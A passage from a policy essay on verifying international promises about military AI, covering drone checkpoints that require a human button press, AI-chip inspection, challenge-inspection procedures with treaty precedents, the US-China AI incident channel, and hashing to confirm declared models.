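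Mittelsteadt's own drone example covers only the basic rule. An invented drone, which carries a missile and has a pilot on the ground, shows how far back inspectors may have to go. They start at the weapon:

1. The latch that holds the missile opens when the weapon controller sends it a current. The inspectors check that no other wire leads to the latch.
2. The weapon controller takes orders from the flight computer, which is in a quarantine zone because it runs the secret target-recognition model. As built, the drone fails.
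3. The engineers add a checkpoint in front of the controller. It accepts coordinates from the flight computer, but it accepts a release order only with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each signature works once, so the flight computer can pass on the pilot's order but cannot forge one or reuse an old one.
4. The key is in a device at the pilot's ground station. If the station's computer can request a signature, an AI program running on it could fire the missile from the ground. The engineers therefore rewire the device so that it signs only when someone presses a physical button.

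Every path to the latch now begins with a button. If inspectors had stopped at the drone's antenna, they would have learned only that the order arrived by radio, and a computer could have sent it.

This method is awkward for a drone that is itself the weapon, such as the launcher-hunting drone in the specimen declaration, because the navigation software carries out the attack by steering the drone into a lorry. A checkpoint could instead guard the circuit that arms the warhead. But a pilot could then arm the warhead soon after take-off and let the software choose the target, and the drone would still pass inspection. To prevent this, the checkpoint would have to accept an arming order only for a particular target and a short time, which would make the checkpoint longer and harder to inspect.

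Inspectors should also choose the drones at random, as the Americans did with the canisters, because a host that picks the aircraft can prepare it specially. If half of a large fleet had a hidden route from the flight computer to the weapon, eight randomly chosen drones would all lack it in only about one inspection in 256. The findings hold only for the day of the visit, since the host can change the software once the inspectors leave.

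Mittelsteadt admits that most existing systems are too interconnected to divide this way, and that a checkpoint could slow them down. He expects states to introduce zones gradually as they design new weapons, and to keep their most secret technology out of the open parts. He also warns that openness could help a rival mount a cyberattack, because a rival who has studied the checkpoint knows where to look for flaws.

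A drone that passes has a person in the chain of command for firing, but the inspection doesn't test how good that person's judgement is. Approval logs and exercises with planted errors are better evidence of that. The inspectors also learn nothing about reliability, because the recognition model stays in a quarantine zone. They could trace the stop command as they trace the fire command and find out whether closed software can block it, but not whether the command arrives in time.

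### Looking for AI chips

Mittelsteadt also describes a cruder check in which inspectors don't read any code, but open the casing and look for chips designed to run AI. An AI model does a huge number of multiplications, many of which can happen at the same time. An ordinary processor (CPU) does few calculations at once, while graphics processors and single-purpose chips (ASICs) do many, often with less precise numbers and faster access to memory. If the weapon controller contains no such chip and isn't linked to a subsystem that has one, AI probably does not control the weapon. Mittelsteadt regards this as a first pass that shows which systems need a closer look.

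The check assumes that AI systems need AI chips. Mittelsteadt's evidence in 2021 included a McKinsey estimate that ASICs would make up 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems within five years. That period has now ended, but even if the estimate was right, the check could fail for small drones. Mittelsteadt concedes that CPUs may be enough for them, so finding no AI chip in a small drone does not show that it has no AI.

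He adds that a system which runs too slowly on a CPU may not be much of a threat. This is reasonable for a weapon that has to intercept a missile, but less reassuring for a drone looking for a parked lorry, because the target won't move during a short delay. Mittelsteadt notes that more efficient software could also widen the range of weapons that work without special chips.

Finding an AI chip, like the one in the wreck at Zaporizhzhia, proves little by itself, because inspectors would still have to trace what the chip could control. They would also need an agreed way to recognise AI chips, which come in many designs. If a manufacturer built AI circuits into an ordinary-looking processor, opening the casing would not be enough to identify them.

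### Rules that outsiders can check from a distance

States could avoid much of this by making promises about things outsiders can see. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest limits on physical features such as size, weight, endurance and payload. Governments that feared swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Several Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missiles because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

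Such a physical limit also bans weapons nobody objected to, including small drones with a human pilot. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control mostly succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable, and few armies that have come to rely on small drones would give them up to settle a doubt about software. The limit may also be hard to check, because many military drones look the same as civilian ones, unlike battleships, which are easy to tell from cargo ships (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023, *Dual Use Deception*). States would then need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections, which the limit was supposed to avoid.

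Lamberth and Scharre also suggest rules on observable behaviour, like those in the incidents agreement that Scharre had proposed with Horowitz. They acknowledge that an update can change a system's behaviour overnight and that some uses of AI, such as in nuclear command, produce no behaviour to observe.

The history of aerial bombing suggests that a rule is fragile if a state can break it by accident. Germany and Britain entered the Second World War seeking to avoid bombing each other's cities, and the restraint lasted until August 1940, when German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. An unreliable AI system makes accidents more likely, so a navy that promises how its uncrewed ships will behave is also making a promise about their reliability.

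### Why assurance and secrecy conflict

Promises about what happens inside a machine can't all be replaced by promises about its size or movements. Checking them brings back the inspectors, along with an objection from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see it as an important reason why arms control is rare. Their argument has four premises:

1. A state will restrain itself only if it can tell that its rival is doing the same.
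2. To tell, it needs information about the rival's forces, and often access to them.
3. The same information can reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in an arms race or a war.
4. The rival will refuse access that costs it more security than the agreement brings.

A deal is therefore possible only if one side can safely give enough access to reassure the other. Sometimes no level of access is both safe and sufficient, so two governments can't make a deal even though both want the limit.

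The premises do not hold equally for every promise. The first is weak where a state benefits from its own restraint, as with human control of nuclear launches. The second matters less for missile silos, which satellites can count, than for software. The third is the one engineers are most likely to be able to change, because access reveals weaknesses only if the evidence of compliance is mixed with other secrets.

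Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, describes how a dispute over inspections helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides had other differences too, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Each government had chosen its number by deciding how much doubt it could accept, not by scientific calculation.

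Daley (2026) claims in *Proving the Negative* that with AI, solving one verification problem can make another worse. In his example, the United States and China agree to declare and monitor very large training runs. The monitored state fears that the other side will use AI to extract secrets from harmless-looking data, so it provides less. The monitoring state becomes less certain of compliance, and its domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analytical software can speed up this loop, because the software that helps find violations also helps find secrets.

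Something similar could happen with weapons. Suppose every drone in a fleet sent a rival a daily message confirming only that its checkpoint was unchanged. After a year, gaps in the messages might show how many drones were under repair, which units had moved and how long they took to return to service. The host might report once a month instead, but that would leave the rival unsure for 30 days at a time whether the checkpoints had changed. The host also has to consider what better software could extract from the stored messages ten years later.

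The quarrel at Votkinsk suggests that the loop can be stopped. The Soviets feared that the X-ray machine would show too much, so they restricted its use. This left the Americans uncertain and led to a protest at the highest level, but the two sides ended the quarrel within a month by changing the machine. They had advantages that AI inspectors would lack. The disputed question could be settled by measuring a length and a diameter, a binding treaty had already established the right to measure them, and both governments wanted the treaty to survive. Daley, however, thinks that good design can only slow the loop.

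### Checks that reveal only the answer

Managed access is one response to the third premise. Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that the effect of a monitoring technology depends partly on whether it allows "demonstrable control over information". A promise by the inspectors to ignore what they should not see does not give the host that control. Daley's version of the requirement, which he calls filterability, is that the host must be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and the system must separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. The host still can't control what a rival's intelligence agencies deduce from other sources.

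Nuclear experts have practised such separation with real equipment. In March 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran a mock inspection at a former military site in Switzerland. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes the exercise, which aimed to confirm that objects at the site were not nuclear weapons. The team measured neutrons and gamma rays but kept the output to a minimum. *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023) reports that the team stored no data during the measurements and recorded no spectra, the detailed readings that could show what a radioactive object contains. Confirming absence is easier than inspecting a real warhead, because an object that isn't a weapon has fewer secrets to protect.

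An equivalent for software might be a sealed computer that reads the code of a drone's checkpoint, runs an agreed test and displays only "pass" or "fail". Both sides would have to trust the computer. The host would worry that it secretly keeps a copy of the code, and the inspectors would worry that the host has rigged it to display "pass". They could build two and let the inspectors choose one to use and take the other apart, but this helps only if the inspectors can recognise tampering in a modern chip.

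Zero-knowledge protocols are a mathematical way for one party to prove a statement to another without revealing anything except that it is true. An army might use one to prove that a secret program satisfies an agreed rule. The proof would not show that the program is the one installed in the army's drones, or that the rule was worth checking. Daley adds that, under stated assumptions, the mathematics limits what the exchange itself reveals, but it can't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

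The prospects are better for data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes special-purpose verification hardware for data centres, together with a jointly checked data centre that can process confidential evidence. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that armed forces would use AI for very sensitive work, it concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. It rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort. Data centres are easier to verify because they stay in one place and have room for extra equipment, whereas a drone has little spare space, and a device that reports on its software could also reveal its position.

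| Check | Stage it has reached |
|---|---|
| X-ray and neutron measurements of missiles | Inspectors used them under binding treaties; the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026 |
| Radiation measurements that withhold detailed data | Mock inspection with real detectors in 2023 |
| Methods that limit what a digital check reveals | Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow tasks, but not across a whole system facing a hostile state |
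| Privacy-preserving checks in data centres | Design proposals that need new hardware and perhaps five years of work |
| Verification zones, checkpoints and chip inspection in weapons | Proposals from 2021 whose practicality engineers still need to assess |

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a reason not to dismiss the later rows. In his review of nuclear agreements, the strongest widely used system of each type had no known major failure, and each had developed from a weaker one. American and Soviet inspectors, for instance, examined medium-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones. Baker recommends starting now to develop inspection methods that protect secrets, and beginning with a limited system that governments can expand when they have the will. But he is writing about training large models on specialised chips, and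 nobody has shown that the lesson applies to drones.

The early failures he describes are a more direct warning. International inspectors used to concentrate on the nuclear sites that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection. An air force could similarly open one type of drone to inspectors, pass every test, and keep another type in an undeclared hangar.

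### Who inspects

The host's risk also depends on who the inspectors work for. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes an analysis of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The analysis came from a two-day research event in April 2026, which was based on Uppsala University's arms-control data and attended by about 60 arms-control specialists and students. Treaties between two states used inspectors from the parties themselves 95 per cent of the time and inspectors from an institution 4.9 per cent of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time.

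One reason to use a common inspectorate is that it would need far fewer visits. If each of the 54 states that had endorsed the Political Declaration by early 2024 inspected every other once a year, they would need 2,862 visits. A common inspectorate could visit each state once with 54. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. With a common inspectorate, a host also does not have to show its equipment directly to a rival, although it still has to trust the inspectors not to pass on what they learn.

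Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors from the parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want an AI treaty to rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with site visits as a backstop, some of them triggered automatically. They propose a new organisation modelled on the one that inspects chemical plants. Their counts record which arrangements negotiators chose but don't measure which caught more cheats. The monitoring they propose also suits data centres better than weapons.

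A voluntary multilateral promise fits neither pattern. The Political Declaration and the REAIM Pathways create no inspectorate and give no state the right to enter another's bases. When the Soviets refused the X-ray in 1990, the American commander could cite a treaty provision and have the canister opened. An inspector refused under a voluntary promise could only leave and report the refusal. A government that wanted to convince others it was keeping its promise could still invite a team from a country its rivals trust, agree on one question about one type of drone, and let the team publish the answer.

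Recruiting the inspection team may be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. How serious this is depends on what the inspectors have to determine. Judging whether a recognition model is reliable might require people whom AI companies would hire at once, but tracing a fire command through a short checkpoint program requires good software and electronics engineers, whom a public body can more easily afford.

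## Challenge: how a doubt is raised and answered

American inspectors already lived beside the factory at Votkinsk when a suspicious railcar came out. A doubt about military AI is more likely to arise far from any inspector, over the wreck of a drone or a leaked log. A challenge is a formal request, prompted by a specific doubt, that a party explain itself or admit inspectors. It can have up to five steps:

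- Request for clarification: a state sends another a written question and asks for an answer by a certain date.
- Consultation: officials or experts from both sides meet to go through the answer.
- Visit by invitation: the challenged state admits outsiders to a place it has chosen and can call the visit off.
- Inspection without a right of refusal: the challenger names the place, and the other state has agreed beforehand to let inspectors in.
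- Public finding: someone publishes what the evidence shows and how far the challenged state cooperated.

Suppose a government has declared that its drones fly home when they lose their radio link, and a neighbour asks why one of them attacked instead. If the government replies that a technician loaded the wrong settings and encloses the repair order, the matter may end there. If it doesn't reply, the neighbour has to decide whether to pursue the challenge. With each further step, the challenged state reveals more secrets and the challenger risks more of its reputation if it is wrong.

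### A right that no state has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains one of the strongest rights of challenge in any large treaty. Its Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, begins with questions between members. A member that receives one must answer within 10 days and explain how its information resolves the doubt. Without the duty to explain, a government could send a thousand pages and leave the challenger to search them.

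A state can also send its question through the treaty's Executive Council, which has 41 members. The council forwards the question within 24 hours, the accused state has 10 days to answer, and the council passes the answer back within another 24 hours. After about 12 days, the challenger has either an answer or a record that the accused state did not give one. If the challenger finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more, and the council may call for a group of experts to examine the evidence and write a factual report. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the challenger can request a special session of all the treaty's members.

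The treaty encourages states to ask questions first, but they may at any time request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It must let them establish the relevant facts, but it may protect unrelated secrets and propose alternatives to full access.

The Executive Council can stop an inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has 12 hours to do so and needs the votes of three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. When both sit on the council, nine abstentions among the other 39 members are enough for the inspection to go ahead. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of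 the council's 51 members vote for it. A few abstentions could therefore allow a chemical weapons inspection but block a nuclear test inspection.

After a chemical weapons inspection, all members receive a report on the facts and the access the host gave. The council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay part of the cost.

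In nearly thirty years, no challenge inspection has taken place. States tend not to use such rights when a great power protects the suspected violator, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Syria, which Russia protected, is an example. On 14 April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites in response to a chemical attack on the town of Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and calls the choice of one target questionable. Russia would have needed 30 other votes to stop an inspection. But it had a veto in the UN Security Council, where the treaty's members can take the gravest cases, so the accusers might have gone to great trouble for a finding that had no consequences.

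A patron can't explain every case of restraint, and the procedure gives accusers reasons to hesitate. They have to submit the information behind their concern, which may expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they cleared it, even if lorries removed the chemicals the night before. It can also respond with its own request for an inspection. The longer nobody uses the right, the more hostile the first request will seem. Some states may have obeyed the treaty because they feared an inspection, but a record without inspections can't show how many.

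To meet the 10-day deadline, governments must also get information from private companies. When a clarification request concerns a company, BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gives that company five working days to supply information. A defence ministry whose drones run a contractor's classifier would need a similar power before it could promise a rival an answer in 10 days.

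### The Vienna Document

The closest precedent for a challenge under a non-binding promise is the Vienna Document, an agreement on military openness among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It is politically binding, meaning the states have undertaken to follow it but no court can enforce it. According to the OSCE, they exchange data on their forces every year, give notice of large exercises and accept up to three inspections a year.

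Within that quota, a state undertakes to accept any inspection request it receives. It need not accept more than one inspection a year from the same country, it can keep inspectors out of sensitive places, and it can cite force majeure (circumstances beyond its control). Separate evaluation visits check the annual data. In an earlier edition, which the archive CVCE (2005) reproduces, states that report more military units receive more of these visits.

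A quota protects the host from harassment, but 56 other states share three inspections. Friendly governments can use them up on routine trips, and inspections during a spring crisis may leave none for the autumn. In 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, a Russian official said that other states had exhausted the year's quotas and that an inspection in the coming days would be the last (Ynet, 2014). Russia could refuse every later request that year without breaking its promise.

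The Document also lets a state demand an explanation of unusual military activity, with a reply due within 48 hours. Many states tried to use this mechanism during Russia's build-up near Ukraine in April 2021 and again that December, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. Their questions did not prevent the invasion in February 2022. Other states didn't need Russia's answer to know the troops were there, because satellites could photograph them, but satellites can't photograph a software setting.

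Since then the system has lost much of its value where it matters most. Russia refused to take part in the annual data exchange, according to a letter described in Rosa Hernández's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). Without the data, evaluation teams have no figures to check. The states had also planned to reissue the Document at least every five years, as an OSCE article on the 2011 revision explains, but the latest edition is still the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011).

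A government can publish a finding on its own when no council exists to do it. The U.S. State Department (2025) reports every year on other countries' compliance with political commitments as well as treaties. The report's chapter on the Vienna Document has separate entries for Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Russia. A similar report could cover promises on military AI without anyone's permission, although readers in Moscow or Beijing would treat it as an accusation by a rival.

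### North Korea in 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under binding agreements with individual states. Most of its inspections are routine, but it can request a special inspection when it considers its information insufficient.

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared its nuclear material a month later, and inspectors began checking. Their analysis suggested that it had undeclared plutonium, according to an IAEA fact sheet. Two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste might have held the explanation. According to another IAEA account, the agency had never used a special inspection at an undeclared site, and it first proposed an informal visit, which it thought would be "less dramatic". It formally requested a special inspection only after that proposal failed and a mission went to Pyongyang in January 1993.

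Hans Blix, the agency's director general, described what followed in a report reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). On 9 February he requested access to the two sites and to additional information. North Korea agreed to discuss the discrepancies but refused to open the sites. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. On 11 May the council called on North Korea to comply.

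A week after the board's finding, the agency offered to discuss arrangements to protect any military secrets at the sites. North Korea still refused. It did admit inspectors to service the agency's cameras and other equipment, and in June it suspended its withdrawal from the treaty. It also kept proposing consultations, which took place in Pyongyang in September but produced no progress. A state can reduce the embarrassment of refusing an inspection by offering talks and minor access, because it can then claim to be cooperating. A deadline for each step would make this tactic harder to use.

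The agency never got its special inspection. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's known plutonium production and postponed the question of the two sites. The country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The challenge still led the board to find that North Korea had broken its agreement and that inspectors could not verify its material, although the board could not say how much plutonium the country was hiding. The board could make this finding because North Korea had accepted a binding duty to admit inspectors.

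### Whether a voluntary promise can carry a right of challenge

A right of challenge requires a duty to answer, and a voluntary promise can create one. Under the Vienna Document, states took on a duty to admit inspectors without making it law. Making the duty law would not guarantee access, since nobody forced North Korea to open its sites to the IAEA. The IAEA's real advantages were a board with the authority to declare a breach and a route to the Security Council. States could give a neutral panel the authority to publish findings on a voluntary promise, but they could not easily replace the Security Council.

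Consenting to inspection in advance can make a state's later refusal much more damaging, even without a court. A government that decides whether to admit inspectors only after an accusation has good reasons to refuse even if it is innocent, such as protecting its radio frequencies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 challenged states are in breach and 18 of those refuse inspection. If 24 of the 80 innocent states also refuse, only 18 of the 42 refusals, or 43 per cent, come from states in breach. Now suppose that all 100 had agreed in advance to a narrow inspection with rules that protect unrelated secrets, and that 18 states in breach still refuse but only four innocent ones do. Then 18 of the 22 refusals, or 82 per cent, come from states in breach.

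It is less certain whether that damage deters anyone. Refusing may do real harm to a government that needs allies, export customers or votes in parliament, but one already at war and under sanctions may hardly notice. When Russia withheld its data under the Vienna Document, it had already suffered far greater harm for invading Ukraine.

A challenger can make its request harder to refuse by offering to let a neutral team examine the same setting on its own drones in the same week. The challenged state then can't as easily dismiss the request as spying. The offer also discourages frivolous challenges, because each one exposes the challenger's own drones to inspection. Equal access can still reveal more about one state than the other, since inspecting one type of armed drone covers the whole force of a state that has only that type, but a fraction of the force of a state that has forty. The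 state with fewer types might accept an inspection of only one component, or ask for several types to be inspected in return.

The most serious objection is that states will promise less if others can challenge their promises. REAIM's recent history gives this some support, since Afina reported that some governments disliked more concrete policies even in a non-binding text. A government that expects questions might replace "an operator approves every target" with "operators exercise appropriate care", which nobody can disprove. It might also decline to sign.

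The objection is probably right about any procedure that every signatory would have to accept, but states could make the procedure optional. A government could sign the general promise, then consent to challenges on a single entry in its declaration, such as what its drones do when they lose their communications link. Other governments could keep their vague wording, but they would have no right to challenge the first government until they accepted the same procedure. Membership might stay small for years, but the first members would lose little by starting with each other. The objection still holds for the states with the most to hide, since they would stay outside.

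### Triggers that need no accuser

States with a right of challenge may not want to use it, as the chemical treaty shows. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose automatic triggers for a future AI treaty. A monitoring network would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that operators send voluntarily. An unusual pattern in computing would start a challenge without any state having to accuse another.

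Such data could reveal a large training run but not a new setting in a drone. A challenge about weapons would need other evidence, such as reports of strikes inside an area that a state has declared off limits, or records showing more munitions fired than approvals logged. The state concerned holds much of this information and might not share it.

Suppose, however, that such data exist for 500 declared systems, of which 10 are in breach. A trigger catches 80 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 8 of the 10 systems in breach and misses two. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 490, which is 24 or 25 systems. About three in four challenges are therefore false, although the trigger is right about 95 per cent of compliant systems. The lower its false-flag rate, the more a challenge means:

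| Compliant systems wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of challenges that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 24.5 | 25% |
| 2% | 8 | 9.8 | 45% |
| 1% | 8 | 4.9 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 0.5 | 94% |

The table uses a fixed detection rate of 80 per cent, but in practice a trigger with a higher threshold for unusual behaviour will also miss more breaches. When breaches are rarer, a larger share of challenges is false, as with the classifier's flags on a road with few launchers.

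The figures also assume that the trigger runs only once. If it runs every month and its errors are independent, 46 per cent of compliant systems, or about 225, will set it off at least once a year (1 − 0.95^12). Their owners would soon stop taking the flags seriously, and other people might too.

One solution is for a flag to prompt a request for clarification before any inspection. Suppose that the owners of compliant systems can explain nine in ten false flags by sending a maintenance record, and that the owner of one of the eight systems in breach avoids inspection with a plausible lie. That leaves seven correct flags and two or three false ones, so about three quarters of the inspections would be justified. The first round still requires 32 or 33 written answers, but that is manageable, and no government has to admit inspectors because of a flag alone.

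An automatic trigger still involves politics, because governments would have to agree on the threshold. They would argue over it before knowing whose systems it would flag, which may make agreement easier. They would also have to decide what happens after a flag. If a council must vote before inspectors travel, states that were afraid to accuse a great power may be just as afraid to vote against it. Anyone who knows the threshold can also stay just below it, or feed the network false data to get a rival flagged.

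### One drone strike, from allegation to finding

The launcher-hunting drone in the specimen declaration shows how a challenge might work. Its government has declared that the drone strikes only targets at least 2 km from any town, that an operator approves each target no more than 60 seconds before impact, and that a drone that loses its link before approval flies home. Suppose the government has also agreed to answer challenges within 10 days and to accept one inspection a year by a neutral team. On 3 May at 14:11, one of these drones destroys a milk lorry in a neighbouring country, 800 metres from a town. The neighbour had been jamming the drone's control frequencies since 14:02.

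1. Allegation, day 0. Police photograph the wreck and record its position. They put the memory chip in a bag, which they and a diplomat from a neutral country both seal. The jamming unit saves its raw radio recordings, and the neighbour publishes a cryptographic hash of each file. It can later prove that it has not altered the recordings, without yet revealing what is in them.
2. Request for clarification, day 2. The neighbour asks who approved the target, when and over which radio link. It also asks the army to preserve the approval log, the operator's video, the duty roster and a copy of the software version in use.
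3. Answer, day 12. The army replies that an operator approved the target at 14:10:20 over a backup frequency. It supplies the log entry and a hash of the complete log.
4. Consultation, day 16. Experts confirm that the two sides' clocks agree to within two seconds. The neighbour produces its recordings, which contain no signal on the backup frequency. The army says the receiver was too far away to pick one up. Both sides sign minutes listing what they agree on and what they dispute.
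5. Visit by invitation, day 24. The army shows the neutral team its ground station but not its maintenance records. The team takes a sealed copy of the log, checks it against the hash from day 12 and writes down every request that the army refused.
6. Compulsory inspection, day 30. With both sides watching, the team opens the sealed bag and reads the chip. The drone received its last order at 14:01, and its setting for a lost link was "continue attack". The team then picks eight drones from the same unit at random, finds the same setting in two of them and seals copies of all eight settings.
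7. Public finding, day 45. The team publishes its conclusions with the army's reply attached, and a neutral archive keeps the sealed evidence.

The team can state firmly that the strike took place too close to a town. It can also state that no approval reached the drone in the last minute, if the seal was intact. The log is genuine. The operator did press the button at 14:10:20, but the drone was already attacking on its own and never received the order. An outsider who saw only the log would have concluded that a person authorised the strike.

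The team can't say who is responsible for the setting. A commander may have ordered it, or a technician may have copied it from a test drone, and the team was refused access to the maintenance records that could show which happened. The team should state this in its report, including the refusal, as the chemical treaty requires inspectors to do.

The order of the steps matters almost as much as the evidence. If the police had kept the chip unsealed for a month, the army could have accused them of rewriting it. If the neighbour had shown its recordings on day 2, the army could have tailored its answer to them. If nobody had asked for the software on day 2, a routine update could have erased the setting from the other drones before the inspectors arrived.

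Someone also has to appoint the team. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, counted 13 arrangements for challenge inspections in Uppsala University's arms-control data. Institutions such as treaty bodies carry out nine of them, although they carry out only 21 per cent of all inspection arrangements in the data. Negotiators seem to have preferred a neutral body where they expected accusations, though the number of arrangements is small.

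### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China took the most recent step towards such a procedure. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. China's State Council confirmed it the next day in almost the same wording but kept the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel on 10 November as a direct line for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents.

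An alert, unlike a challenge, normally comes from the state whose own system has gone wrong. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by accident, Washington could tell Beijing before Beijing mistook it for an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several American specialists on the planned channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods if it protects sensitive information.

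Either government could also use the channel to request clarification about a drone or a suspicious cyberattack, but nothing published so far requires the other side to answer or sets a deadline. On 17 November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of late November 2026, no public report shows that either government has used the channel.

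Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In that interview he spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions" and "no major military operation". The first wording would cover a single drone strike, but the later ones might not.

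The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more general. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report does not mention an agreement on military decisions. If China used the new channel to ask about an American drone strike, Washington could reply that one strike is not a major operation, and Beijing would have no agreed text to cite in response.

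## Copied models: knowing which model was declared and where it runs

Unlike a missile, a model can be in many places at once. Inspectors can number a missile, seal its canister and count it, and if its owner moves it to another base, the first base has one fewer. But a technician can copy a drone classifier's weights onto a memory card in seconds, leaving the original file unchanged. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and a thousand others would cost little more than the cards.

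This complicates any declaration that names a version, as the specimen for the launcher-hunting drone does. Once an army has declared classifier 4.2, an outsider may want to know three things:

- Is this file the declared model?
- Does this machine run it?
- Do undeclared copies exist elsewhere?

### What a matching hash proves

A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file of any length, can show that the file is the declared model. Mittelsteadt runs the Book of Genesis, almost 40,000 words in the King James Version, through a common hash function called SHA-256 and gets a string of 64 characters. The same text always produces the same string, but changing a single comma would produce a completely different one. Nobody can practically work out the text from the string.

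Suppose the army declares the hash of its weights file in March. In June an inspector hashes a file on the army's server and gets the same 64 characters. The inspector knows that this is exactly the declared file, without seeing any of the weights. To cheat, the army would need a different file with the same hash. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible outputs, so a computer that tried a billion billion files a second would need something like 10^51 years to find one. Mittelsteadt notes that some officially backed hash functions have had flaws, but he considers a break in the best ones extremely unlikely. Bitcoin relies on hashing, so anyone who could break its hash function would have had a huge financial incentive to do so.

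The inspector has to control the calculation, because the army could program its own computer to print the declared hash whatever file is on the disk. The hash should cover the settings as well as the weights. Otherwise the army could lower the threshold at which the classifier flags a vehicle without changing the hash.

A hash mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash, and so does replacing the whole model. Comparing the two hashes doesn't show which happened.

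Hashing also hides less when the army uses a model that anyone can download. An enemy could hash every openly released model, find the one that matches the declared hash, and practise fooling its own copy. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and revealing the number only to inspectors. This is a form of cryptographic commitment, which fixes what a party must show later without revealing it now. Harack and colleagues make such commitments central to their plans for data centres.

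### Whether the machine runs the declared file

Finding the right file on a drone's memory card doesn't show that the drone uses it, because the card may also hold another file that the drone loads at take-off.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for data centres that relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip. The chip hashes the weights and code running there and signs the hash with its own secret key. An outsider can then compare the signed hash from an official test with one from everyday use. Scher and Thiergart consider the problem solved in principle and estimate that a working version would take one to four years. But they warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and when they wrote, Nvidia's version for its H100 chip worked only on one chip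 at a time.

Another idea, from Harack and colleagues, is to send a chip an unpredictable problem that it can solve quickly only if the declared model is already in its memory. Loading a large model takes at least several seconds, so a late answer would be suspicious. The outsider could challenge every declared chip at the same moment so that none could answer for another. Nobody has yet designed a suitable problem. The method would probably work poorly on a drone, whose classifier may be so small that the declared model and a secret one fit in memory together.

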